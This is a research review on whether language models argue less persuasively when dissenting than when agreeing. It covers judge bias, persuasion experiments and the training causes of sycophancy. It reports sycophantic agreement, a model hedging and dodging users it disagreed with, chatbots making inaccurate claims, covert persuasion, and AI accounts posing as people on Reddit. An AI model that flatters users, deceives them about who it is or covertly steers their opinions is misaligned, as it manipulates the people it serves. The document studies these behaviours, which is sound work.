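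Taking more votes doesn't solve this either. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. With the weakest judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. For the MiniMax judges, the correlation between votes' errors was about 0.7. By the earlier formula for replies in the same thread, five such votes contain about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Combining models from different developers also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

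### Where models and people differ about what persuades

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read 833 political debates from a website where users voted on who argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict in 60.5% of cases, about the same as an individual voter (60.7%). But a judge can be as accurate as a person while making different mistakes, so these averages don't show whether GPT-4's mistakes favour agreement or dissent. Only mistakes that do would distort the comparison between the two.

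Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, looked at the mistakes more closely using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models judged each reply separately while playing the role of the poster. Their agreement with the real outcomes (kappa) ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with each other much more than with people.

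Low kappas are partly to be expected, because one poster's reaction is hard for anyone to predict. The differences in what the models and people responded to are more informative:

| Feature of the reply | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Links to sources | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Vocabulary unlike the original post's | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
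| Definite, confident wording | More persuasive | No clear effect |
| "We" and "our" | No clear effect | Less persuasive |

These are associations within one forum whose members invite disagreement, and the individual effects are small. The difference over vocabulary is still a concern because a reply that agrees with a thread will often reuse its terms, while a dissenting reply is more likely to bring in new ones. A judge that has read the thread could mark down dissent for using new terms, which people reward. Models also gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, which would matter if agreeing and dissenting texts relied on them to different degrees.

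A judge's preferences can hide a gap in argument strength as well as create one. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and people in India and the US to choose the more constructive of two comments on homophobic or Islamophobic threads. Both comments took the same stance, but one argued by strict logic and the other balanced different viewpoints. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose the balanced comment, but GPT-4 was 2.46 times more likely than people to do so. It put more emphasis than people did on politeness and multiple viewpoints, and less on logic and facts.

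GPT-4 is now an old model, and a constructive comment isn't necessarily a strong argument. But if a current judge also rewards balance, it could score heavily hedged text highly. Amayuelas and colleagues found more hedging in opposing text, so this preference would make the opposing side look stronger than it did to readers who wanted a clear case.

### Auditing a judge

The first check is to show the judge every pair in both orders. If it picks the agreeing text 68% of the time when that text comes first and 56% when it comes second, the figure to use is the average, 62%, and the 12-point difference measures the effect of order. The researcher also needs a rule for verdicts that the software can't read. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A. If A were always the agreeing text, this rule alone would create a gap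 between agreeing and dissenting texts.

Researchers should equalise length when the model writes the texts, for example by asking for 100 words, because cutting them afterwards can remove a conclusion. It helps to publish results both with and without this limit. A model that writes more when it agrees may be helping more fully, which is part of what the study is trying to measure, and longer replies also persuaded more people on ChangeMyView. The results with the limit show whether the arguments differ in quality at the same length.

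The judges should come from several developers, including at least one whose models wrote none of the texts, because a model may favour its own writing. Amayuelas and colleagues found that Command A called its own pairs even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did, while Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no such bias. Each judge's results should appear separately, because an average would hide a bias like Command A's.

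These checks can't detect a preference for agreement that all the judges share. Detecting it requires pairs of human-written texts, one agreeing and one dissenting, that people rate as equally strong. An unbiased judge would pick the agreeing text in about half of the pairs. The pairs should cover the same topics as the main study and be of similar length, and each needs enough raters to tell whether the texts are equally strong or a few people were just unsure. The raters should include people from both political sides, because their opinions can affect the ratings.

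### Correcting the judge's score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge picks the agreeing text in 64% of the equal human pairs and in 70% of the pairs written by the model under study. Part of the 70% is presumably the judge's own preference. One way to remove it is to subtract the log-odds:

- Log-odds for model pairs: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847
- Log-odds for equal human pairs: ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.575
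- Difference: 0.847 − 0.575 = 0.272
- Converted back to a probability: 1 / (1 + e^−0.272) = 0.568

After the correction, the agreeing text wins about 57% of the time, which is about 7 points above an even split, down from 20.

Subtracting percentages would give a similar answer here (50 + 70 − 64 = 56%), but it works badly near the ends of the scale. If the judge picked the agreeing text in 90% of equal pairs and 97% of model pairs, subtraction would give 57%, while the log-odds method would give 78%. Going from 90% to 97% cuts the dissenting text's wins from 10% to 3%, which is proportionally a much larger change than going from 64% to 70%.

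The correction assumes that the judge's preference for agreeing text adds the same amount to the log-odds in model-written pairs as in human-written ones. This could easily be false. Models tend to reuse the same arguments, so their agreeing texts may be more familiar to the judge than those written by people. If the judge would pick the agreeing text in 68% of model-written pairs where both texts are equally strong, the corrected figure would be 52%, which is close to no gap. If it would do so in only 58%, the corrected figure would be 63%.

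The calibration also adds sampling error. With 200 human pairs and 400 model pairs, all independent, the 95% range around the 57% would be about 48% to 65%, so the gap might not exist. With 1,000 of each, the range would be about 52% to 61%.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes a more general approach. It treats each bias as a group of comparisons in which the judge's stated probabilities are systematically wrong, then adjusts those probabilities to match human preferences. The method reduced errors for biases the researchers had specified and for some they hadn't. Agreeing and dissenting texts could be two such groups, but the adjustment would still depend on human ratings of similar texts. The most direct test of the assumption is to have people also rate a random sample of the model-written pairs. If the judge picks the agreeing text in about 64% of the pairs that those people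 rate as equal, the correction is sound.

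## Testing whether readers change their minds

Human ratings are the standard for checking an LLM judge, but readers can admire an argument without changing their minds. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that messages people like are often more persuasive, but that making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

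To measure opinion change, a researcher asks people for their opinion, gives each of them a supporting text, an opposing text or an unrelated one at random, and then asks for their opinion again. The effect of a text is:

- Shift = average final opinion of people who read the text − average final opinion of people who started with the same opinion but read the unrelated one

Recording the initial opinion also makes the estimate far more precise. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations with a chatbot about feminism. Among participants who didn't talk to the chatbot, initial and final opinions correlated at 0.94, so initial opinions accounted for about 88% of the variation in final ones (0.94²). A study of similar people that didn't record initial opinions would need more than eight times as many participants to be equally precise.

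### Why people find agreeable arguments stronger

The classic evidence comes from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Frantzi and colleagues cite as the source on confirmation bias. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. They also swapped the studies' methods between readers, so that each method sometimes produced the result a reader wanted and sometimes the opposite. Both groups found the study that matched their view more convincing and better conducted. People tend to accept welcome evidence at face value and search unwelcome evidence for flaws, which most studies have.

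This can be rational. Someone with good reasons to believe that the death penalty deters murder should suspect a mistake in a study that finds the opposite. But it means the same text will get different ratings from different audiences.

Suppose a supporting and an opposing text are equally well argued, and a neutral reader would give each 6 out of 10. Other readers add a point if they agree with the text and subtract one if they don't. In a community where 90% hold the prevailing view, the supporting text would average 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8, and the opposing text would average 5.2. The gap of 1.6 comes entirely from the readers' own views. A panel split evenly between the two sides would give both texts 6.0, provided that each side favours its own arguments equally. The community's ratings accurately reflect how its members see the texts, but they don't show that the model wrote one better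 than the other.

Both groups in the 1979 experiment also reported that their original views had grown stronger, which suggests that unwelcome arguments can backfire. However, the researchers asked people how their views had changed instead of comparing their answers before and after. Newer experiments that make this comparison find that people usually move toward a chatbot's position, even when they initially disagree with it. A text may therefore persuade readers who give it a low rating.

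### How much room readers have to move

Opinion change is also a biased measure, because readers who already agree can't move much further towards agreement. Suppose members of a forum rate a policy 80 out of 100 on average. A supporting text raises the average to 83, and an opposing text lowers it to 74.

| Text | Points moved | Room available | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 3 | 20 | 15% |
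| Opposing | 6 | 80 | 7.5% |

The opposing text moves readers by more points, but the supporting text covers a larger share of the available room. Points are the right measure of which text changes the forum's opinion more. The share is meant to correct for the ceiling, but it assumes that equally strong texts would cover the same fraction of the distance in either direction. That is doubtful, since hardly any comment could take a reader from 80 to 0. In a community that already agrees, points tend to favour the opposing text and shares tend to favour the supporting one, so neither measure shows which text is better written.

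The average also doesn't show how many readers already gave the highest rating. If 40 of every 100 members rate the policy at 100, the supporting text can't raise their ratings at all. The other 60 start at an average of about 67, and their ratings must have risen by an average of 5 points to produce the overall rise of 3.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found a ceiling of this kind. Their chatbots argued for one of two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US study, the median Trump supporter reported a 100% likelihood of voting. Among Trump supporters who gave a lower figure, talking to the pro-Trump chatbot rather than the pro-Harris one raised the likelihood by 4.0 points, compared with 0.8 points among those already at 100%. For Harris supporters,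 talking to the pro-Harris chatbot rather than the pro-Trump one made a difference of 5.2 points among those who started below 100% and 0.5 points among those already there.

Comparing people's answers before and after, with no control group, can make the problem worse. In Canada, supporters of Mark Carney who started at 100% became 1.2 points less likely to vote after talking to a pro-Carney chatbot, while those who started lower became 5.4 points more likely. Some of each change may have happened without the chatbot, because people at 100% can only stay there or fall, and people who happen to give an unusually low answer tend to give a higher one next time. This is called regression to the mean, and Lin and colleagues give it as the likely reason for a similar fall in Poland. The Canadian fall therefore doesn't show that the chatbot put off Carney's keenest supporters. A control group with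 the same initial answers would show how much of each change would have happened anyway.

Researchers can separate the effect of the model's writing from the limit on how far readers' views can shift by testing human-written texts on the same kind of readers. Suppose that, in the forum above, supporting texts by people also raise the average by 3 points, but opposing texts by people lower it by 8. The model's texts then shift readers as much as people's texts do when they support the forum's view, but 2 points less when they oppose it. The ceiling can't explain this shortfall because it limits human and model texts alike.

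This comparison would need about 780 readers for each of the four kinds of text to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shortfall, assuming that the final opinions of readers who started with the same opinion have a standard deviation of 10 points.

An easier option is to choose issues or readers near the middle of the scale. In the first part of their research for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) chose ten issues with moderate public support to avoid ceiling and floor effects. This gives a fairer comparison of the two texts, but it doesn't show how dissent works in a community that strongly agrees.

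### Experiments that argue both sides

A benchmark with arguments for only one side of each issue can't show a gap between the sides. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults, but each issue had one preset position. The full set was politically balanced, so one could compare the average shifts toward liberal and conservative positions. But the two averages would cover different issues, so any difference between them might come from the issues themselves.

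In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and raised opposition to a $15 federal minimum wage by 13.6 points. Treating the difference as an advantage for the liberal side could be misleading, because people may hold firmer views about the minimum wage. Chen, Kalla and Le acknowledge that arguing one side per issue was a limitation, and they ran a second experiment in which chatbots argued both sides.

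*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also tested arguments for and against a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The table compares its results for a single, openly persuasive conversation with those of the other two-sided experiments. The US election figures come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University article.

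| Experiment | Shift toward one side | Shift toward the other side | Who heard each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues, feminism (11-point scale) | 0.96 toward "not far enough" | 0.38 toward "too far" | A random mix |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, two US policies (share in favour) | 17 to 26 points toward the liberal position, depending on the model | 8 to 12 points toward the conservative position | People who disagreed with it |
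| Lin and colleagues, US election (100-point scale) | 3.9 toward Harris | 1.5 toward Trump | The other candidate's likely voters |
| Lin and colleagues, Canadian election (100-point scale) | 4.55 toward Carney | 5.15 toward Poilievre | A random mix |
| Lin and colleagues, Polish election (100-point scale) | 5.24 toward Trzaskowski | 5.17 toward Nawrocki | A random mix |
| Velez and colleagues, basic income (standard deviations) | 0.22 in favour | 0.42 against | People who disagreed with it |

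The left-leaning or progressive side won clearly in three of the six rows, the two sides were about even in two, and the side against basic income won in the last. So these experiments don't support a general rule that models persuade better for the left, or for whichever side supports a proposal.

In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, all four models moved people about twice as far when arguing for a policy as when arguing against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, moved opponents by 26.2 points and supporters by 11.8. Refusals can't explain the difference, because the models refused to persuade in only one conversation. But supporting the policy was the liberal position on both issues, so the difference could be a side gap, a wording gap or a mixture. The audiences also differed, since each argument went only to people who disagreed with it. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that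 conservatives might have been easier to persuade, that their online recruits might be unusual, and that the result might be specific to these two issues.

The audiences in the basic income experiment differed in the same way, but supporters changed their views more than opponents did. Velez and colleagues chose the issue partly because few Americans have settled views on it. Supporters who had never heard much criticism of the idea may have been easy to persuade, regardless of how well the chatbot argued.

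In both experiments, the chatbot always disagreed with the person it was talking to. The results show that models can dissent persuasively when told to, but the experiments couldn't reveal an agreement gap because they included no agreeing text for comparison.

### What the feminism experiment found about dissent

Frantzi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how a model's arguments change when it dissents. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate their view of feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). One group then recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The others talked for about ten minutes to GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism hadn't gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or simply to discuss the subject.

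Compared with the group that didn't talk to the AI, the "not far enough" conversations moved opinions 0.96 points toward that position (standard error 0.16). The "too far" conversations moved them 0.38 points in the other direction (standard error 0.12). Sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

However, the conversations with no assigned side also moved people, by 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Relative to this baseline, the instruction to argue "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points in that direction, and the instruction to argue "too far" moved them 0.75 points in the opposite direction. As in the Reddit experiment, the gap in levels differs from the gap in shifts. GPT-4o was more persuasive for the pro-feminist side, but the anti-feminist instruction changed its effect on people at least as much as the pro-feminist instruction did. A default stance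 could explain this pattern.

Participants rated the conversations about equally persuasive whichever side GPT-4o took, although one side had shifted opinions about two and a half times as far, so ratings alone would have missed the difference. Ratings were higher when the model flattered users or avoided challenging them, but Frantzi and colleagues found no link between such behaviour and opinion change. That estimate is imprecise, partly because nearly every conversation contained some of this behaviour. Its margin of error is about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect of the "too far" conversations.

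The transcripts were less balanced. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them, and its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on a small test set. GPT-4o introduced evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. It hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55% of them. In the other conversations, it hedged at most 66% of the time and changed the subject at most 27% of the time.

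Gemini also labelled whether GPT-4o engaged with the reasons users gave for their opinions. The study included agreeing and disagreeing users on both sides, so these results fill all four cells of the crossed design described earlier, with a single user as the audience.

| Side the model took | User already agreed | User disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 95.0% | 82.7% |
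| Feminism has gone too far | 91.7% | 24.5% |

The agreement gap is ½[(95.0 + 91.7) − (82.7 + 24.5)], or about 40 percentage points. The side gap is ½[(95.0 + 82.7) − (91.7 + 24.5)], or about 31. GPT-4o engaged less with people it disagreed with, whichever side it argued. The drop was 12 points when it argued the pro-feminist side and 67 when it argued the other, so the 40-point average describes neither case well.

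These figures are better evidence of a tilt toward agreement than anything in the Reddit experiment, but other factors may have contributed to them. Users who disagreed with the model may have given reasons that were harder to answer. The model was also instructed to maintain its side only if tenable, which may have let it back away from the anti-feminist position. And as Frantzi and colleagues note, there may simply be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. Data from a single topic can't show which of these factors matters most.

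### Whether hedged dissent persuades less

Hedging may have only a small effect on how much a text persuades readers. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate their conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. Each extra point of hedging was associated with 0.117 points less movement toward the chatbot's position on a five-point opinion scale. Amayuelas and colleagues found that opposing texts contained 0.43 points more hedging than supporting ones. If the two hedging scales were equivalent and the hedging itself reduced persuasion, the extra hedging would reduce the opposing texts' effect by about 0.05 points (0.43 × 0.117). For comparison, the openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points, also on a five-point scale.

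That calculation is only a rough guide, because hedging might result from a failure to persuade as well as cause it. A chatbot may start adding qualifications when a person resists.

Each extra point for challenging or rebutting the user's position was associated with 0.334 points less movement, nearly three times the figure for hedging. The same caution about cause and effect applies, but a model may lose little persuasiveness by softening its dissent, and may even gain some. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the studies by Lin and Hackenburg, also observe that chatbots were most persuasive when they were polite and argued from evidence. A comment can therefore be effective with readers even if a judge that rewards forceful argument would rate it as timid.

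### Persuasion and accuracy in three elections

Published accounts of the US election result conflict. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead attributes a shift of almost four points to Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. A regression in the supplement by Lin and colleagues fits Waldron's version better, because the choice of chatbot made more difference to people who had initially leaned toward Trump.

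In Canada and Poland, the chatbots for the two main candidates moved people by similar amounts, as the table above shows, so neither country shows a comparable advantage for the left. These averages include people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. Waldron reports larger shifts, of about 10 points, among those who didn't.

Lin and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims with an AI model that they had validated against professional fact-checkers. They found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people supported this finding. Yet these chatbots were just as persuasive as the left-leaning ones in Canada and Poland, so a less accurate chatbot isn't necessarily less persuasive.

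When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than when they told it to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered more than their accuracy. A researcher comparing supporting and opposing text should therefore count the factual claims on each side and check their accuracy separately.

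Taking facts away can also change how the two sides compare. When Lin and colleagues told the Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the shift toward Rafał Trzaskowski, the centrist candidate, fell from 5.24 points to 1.90, and the shift toward Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate, fell from 5.17 to 0.40. The resulting 1.5-point gap could be due to chance, but two sides that are equally persuasive with one prompt may not be with another.

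Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.29 points toward Trzaskowski after talking to the pro-Nawrocki chatbot that avoided facts. Some of this shift may be regression to the mean, since strong supporters have more room to move down than up. But a poor argument for people's own side may also make them doubt that side, in which case a model wouldn't help a community merely by agreeing with it.

The US experiment also shows that agreement and dissent can each look more effective, depending on the outcome. Chatbots changed people's preferences between the candidates mostly when they argued against the person's initial choice. Their effect on the stated likelihood of voting was the reverse:

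| Chatbot | Change in Trump supporters' likelihood of voting | Change in Harris supporters' likelihood of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump | +2.64 points | +0.41 points (not significant) |
| Pro-Harris | +0.23 points (not significant) | +2.37 points |

Dissent looks more powerful than agreement if you measure only preferences, but less powerful if you measure only turnout. However, Lin and colleagues gave the chatbots different instructions for supporters and opponents instead of using paired prompts, so some of the difference between agreeing and dissenting text in both results may come from the instructions.

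### Agreement with the source

Readers respond to who seems to be speaking as well as to the argument. Frantzi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a chatbot was more persuasive when it shared the user's values, and sometimes moved people away from its position when it didn't. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, which found that people are less persuaded by chatbots they think are politically biased. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who generally trusted AI.

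The evidence is mixed. Velez and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who trusted their chatbot and those who didn't. Waldron also describes a study in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought the chatbot was a human expert, so the effect didn't depend on trust in AI.

This matters for the agreement gap because readers draw conclusions about the author of a dissenting comment. Members of r/The_Donald may dismiss a criticism of Trump because it seems to come from an outsider, even if they would have taken the same criticism seriously from a fellow supporter. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of its apparent source, a researcher could show the same opposing text to different readers, describing its author as a long-standing member to some and as a critic of the forum to others. If the text is much more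 persuasive with the first description, dissent is weak partly because of who seems to have written it.

The best-known evidence that models dissent well in a real forum comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, which the forum's moderators revealed in April 2025. Researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there, and their draft paper reported that these comments changed posters' minds three to six times as often as human ones did. One problem with this evidence is that some of the AI accounts posed as people with relevant personal experiences, such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members also hadn't consented to the experiment. After widespread criticism of this breach of research ethics, the researchers decided not to publish.

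The withdrawn draft is weak evidence for any exact figure, and the invented identities may account for some of the persuasion. Still, like the survey experiments, it suggests that models can argue effectively against a person's view. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found an average shift of 15.2 percentage points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 9.4 among all participants. But people on r/ChangeMyView ask for disagreement, which members of a partisan forum usually don't. The Zurich researchers also didn't test how well the same models supported a poster's view, so their results couldn't show a gap between arguing for a view and arguing against it.

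### From surveys to ordinary use

Survey experiments create unusually good conditions for persuasion. Participants have agreed to discuss a political issue at length, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A forum comment is more like the message than the conversation, and is usually shorter.

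The effects can last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the US election experiment. But these figures don't measure how often people have persuasive conversations.

Velez and colleagues tested this in a field experiment that ended in autumn 2026. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

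| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was about a tenth as large, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance. The chatbot could persuade people when the subject came up. In a separate test, researchers paid participants to discuss social media, and a similar hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations.

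The covert effect was small partly because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. In the covert group, 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was about 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

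The experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual, because few people have firm views on the issue and the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot. The deliberately restrained instructions and participants' knowledge that they were in a study may have made it harder. Exposure is less of an obstacle on a political forum than with a private assistant, because forum members come to read political comments. A short remark would still be less persuasive than a long conversation.

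The results for the two sides of the basic income debate suggest that dividing a gap from a survey by ten wouldn't predict its size in ordinary use. In the open conversation, the case against basic income was more persuasive than the case for it, by 0.42 to 0.22, but in the covert condition the case for it had the larger effect, by 0.057 to 0.022.

That reversal may be chance, because the covert effects are small and Velez and colleagues compared the sides only after seeing the data. But it could plausibly have come from what the chatbot wrote. Participants whose chatbot favoured basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot opposed it. The supporting remarks often argued directly for the policy, while the opposing ones often began by acknowledging its benefits. A survey that guarantees one full conversation for each side removes the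 difference in how often the model argues for its side, so it can miss a gap that would matter in ordinary use, or find one in the opposite direction.

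## Working out why the gap exists

A habit such as conceding a policy's benefits before arguing against it could come from the text a model learns from, later training, a developer's rules or the conversation. The six explanations below imply different agreement, side and wording gaps, so a crossed design can rule some of them out. Several may be true together, and the gap in GPT-4's Reddit comments may have a different cause from the gap in essays with no audience.

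### Forum text that mostly agrees

If most replies in partisan forums agree with the comment above them, a model trained to predict forum text will learn to give agreeing replies a higher probability than dissenting ones. Later training starts from these probabilities and adjusts them.

On this account, the agreement gap should already exist in the base model, and it should be about equally large for both sides if their forums are equally one-sided. A side gap would appear only if the training text covered one side better. The mechanism does not imply a wording gap.

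The Reddit sample gives the premise little support, because the real replies that GPT-4 had to replace were mostly neutral. With no user history, GPT-4's comments were also mostly neutral, with a slight lean toward the candidate. Cirulli and colleagues report that only 1.8% of these comments in r/The_Donald and 0.6% in r/HillaryClinton were anti-candidate. Imitation of ordinary forum replies could explain why GPT-4 seldom produces dissent without a user history. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 produced dissent less than 30% of the time when given a critic's history, unless real critics in these forums also rarely post criticism.

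There is better evidence that early training affects the two political sides differently. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well five base models and their five instruction-tuned versions predict politicians' texts in 37 languages. They used perplexity:

- Perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token), where a token's bits are −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it

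A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families by a similar measure in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. With the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, social democratic parties averaged 3.3 points and nationalist parties 0.4. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.

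The left-right divide doesn't fully explain the pattern. In speeches from the European Parliament, the same model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group, but 21.7 for members outside any group. On average, it therefore gave tokens from those members a probability about 18% lower than tokens from the centre-left group.

Instruction tuning hardly changed which groups' language the models predicted well. Across the European Parliament groups, the perplexities of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Whatever makes some parties' language less likely therefore seems to begin in the first stage of training. This is evidence that a side gap starts early, but not much evidence about an agreement gap, because Lerner and Yvon didn't test whether a text agreed with the text before it. They also warn that results could differ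 on social media, since they used only formal speeches and party programmes.

The same measure could test the forum explanation directly. A researcher could take pairs of real replies to the same comment, one agreeing and one dissenting, and calculate a base model's perplexity for each with and without the thread. If adding the thread made the agreeing replies much more predictable and the dissenting ones only slightly so, the base model would have learned that agreement usually comes next. With more compute, the researcher could train two copies of the model on forum text that differs only in its share of dissent, say 10% and 50%, and measure the gap in each.

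### Preference tuning that rewards affirmation

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference tuning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which this is correct. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common version of preference tuning, with human raters and a reward model.)

Their argument begins with the effect of a given reward. Preference tuning looks for responses with high rewards but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose that each response either agrees with the stance conveyed by the prompt or doesn't, and that a share p of responses agrees before tuning. When β is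 small:

- Change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of the others)

Agreement therefore rises if agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average. For example, if p is 60%, β is 1 and the difference in reward is 0.5, the formula gives a rise of 12 percentage points. If all responses of the same kind receive the same reward, the exact calculation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, from 1.5 to 2.47, which raises the share to 71%. If the model had already agreed 99% of the time, the same difference in reward would add only 0.4 points. Tuning has the most effect where the starting model is about equally likely to agree or dissent, which may often be the case with political opinions. When β is large, a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the result, and agreement can fall even if agreeing responses have the higher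 average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then ask where the difference in reward comes from. Only raters' choices between an agreeing response and a non-agreeing one can teach a reward model to favour agreement. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing responses get a higher reward on average when the average log-odds of raters choosing them is positive. A majority of choices isn't enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours disagreement.

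Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared belief matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

This bias favours whichever stance the prompt signals, so it predicts an agreement gap on both political sides but no gap between the sides. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that fits this prediction. In 48% of cases, the 11 models in that work affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

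The prediction differs for one-sided essays. Someone who asks for an essay against the euro has signalled opposition to it, so a sycophantic model should write the essay readily. Sycophancy toward the user is therefore a poor explanation for the weak opposing texts that Amayuelas and colleagues found. In the Reddit experiment, sycophancy could produce either support or opposition, because the thread signals support for the candidate, the critic's history signals opposition, and the theory doesn't specify which signal the model would follow.

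Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased agreement on prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. A preference-tuned model was also more sycophantic than the same model before tuning.

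These results support the mechanism, but correction received higher rewards than agreement on most prompts. That might not be true of political opinions, which often have no correct answer to reward. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues note that the reward models may have scored the agreeing ones higher for their encouraging style.

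Comparing a model before and after tuning gives more direct evidence, and some developers make this possible by releasing checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The model gave in to users' challenges more than twice as often after the preference stage, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the rate stayed high through later training. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

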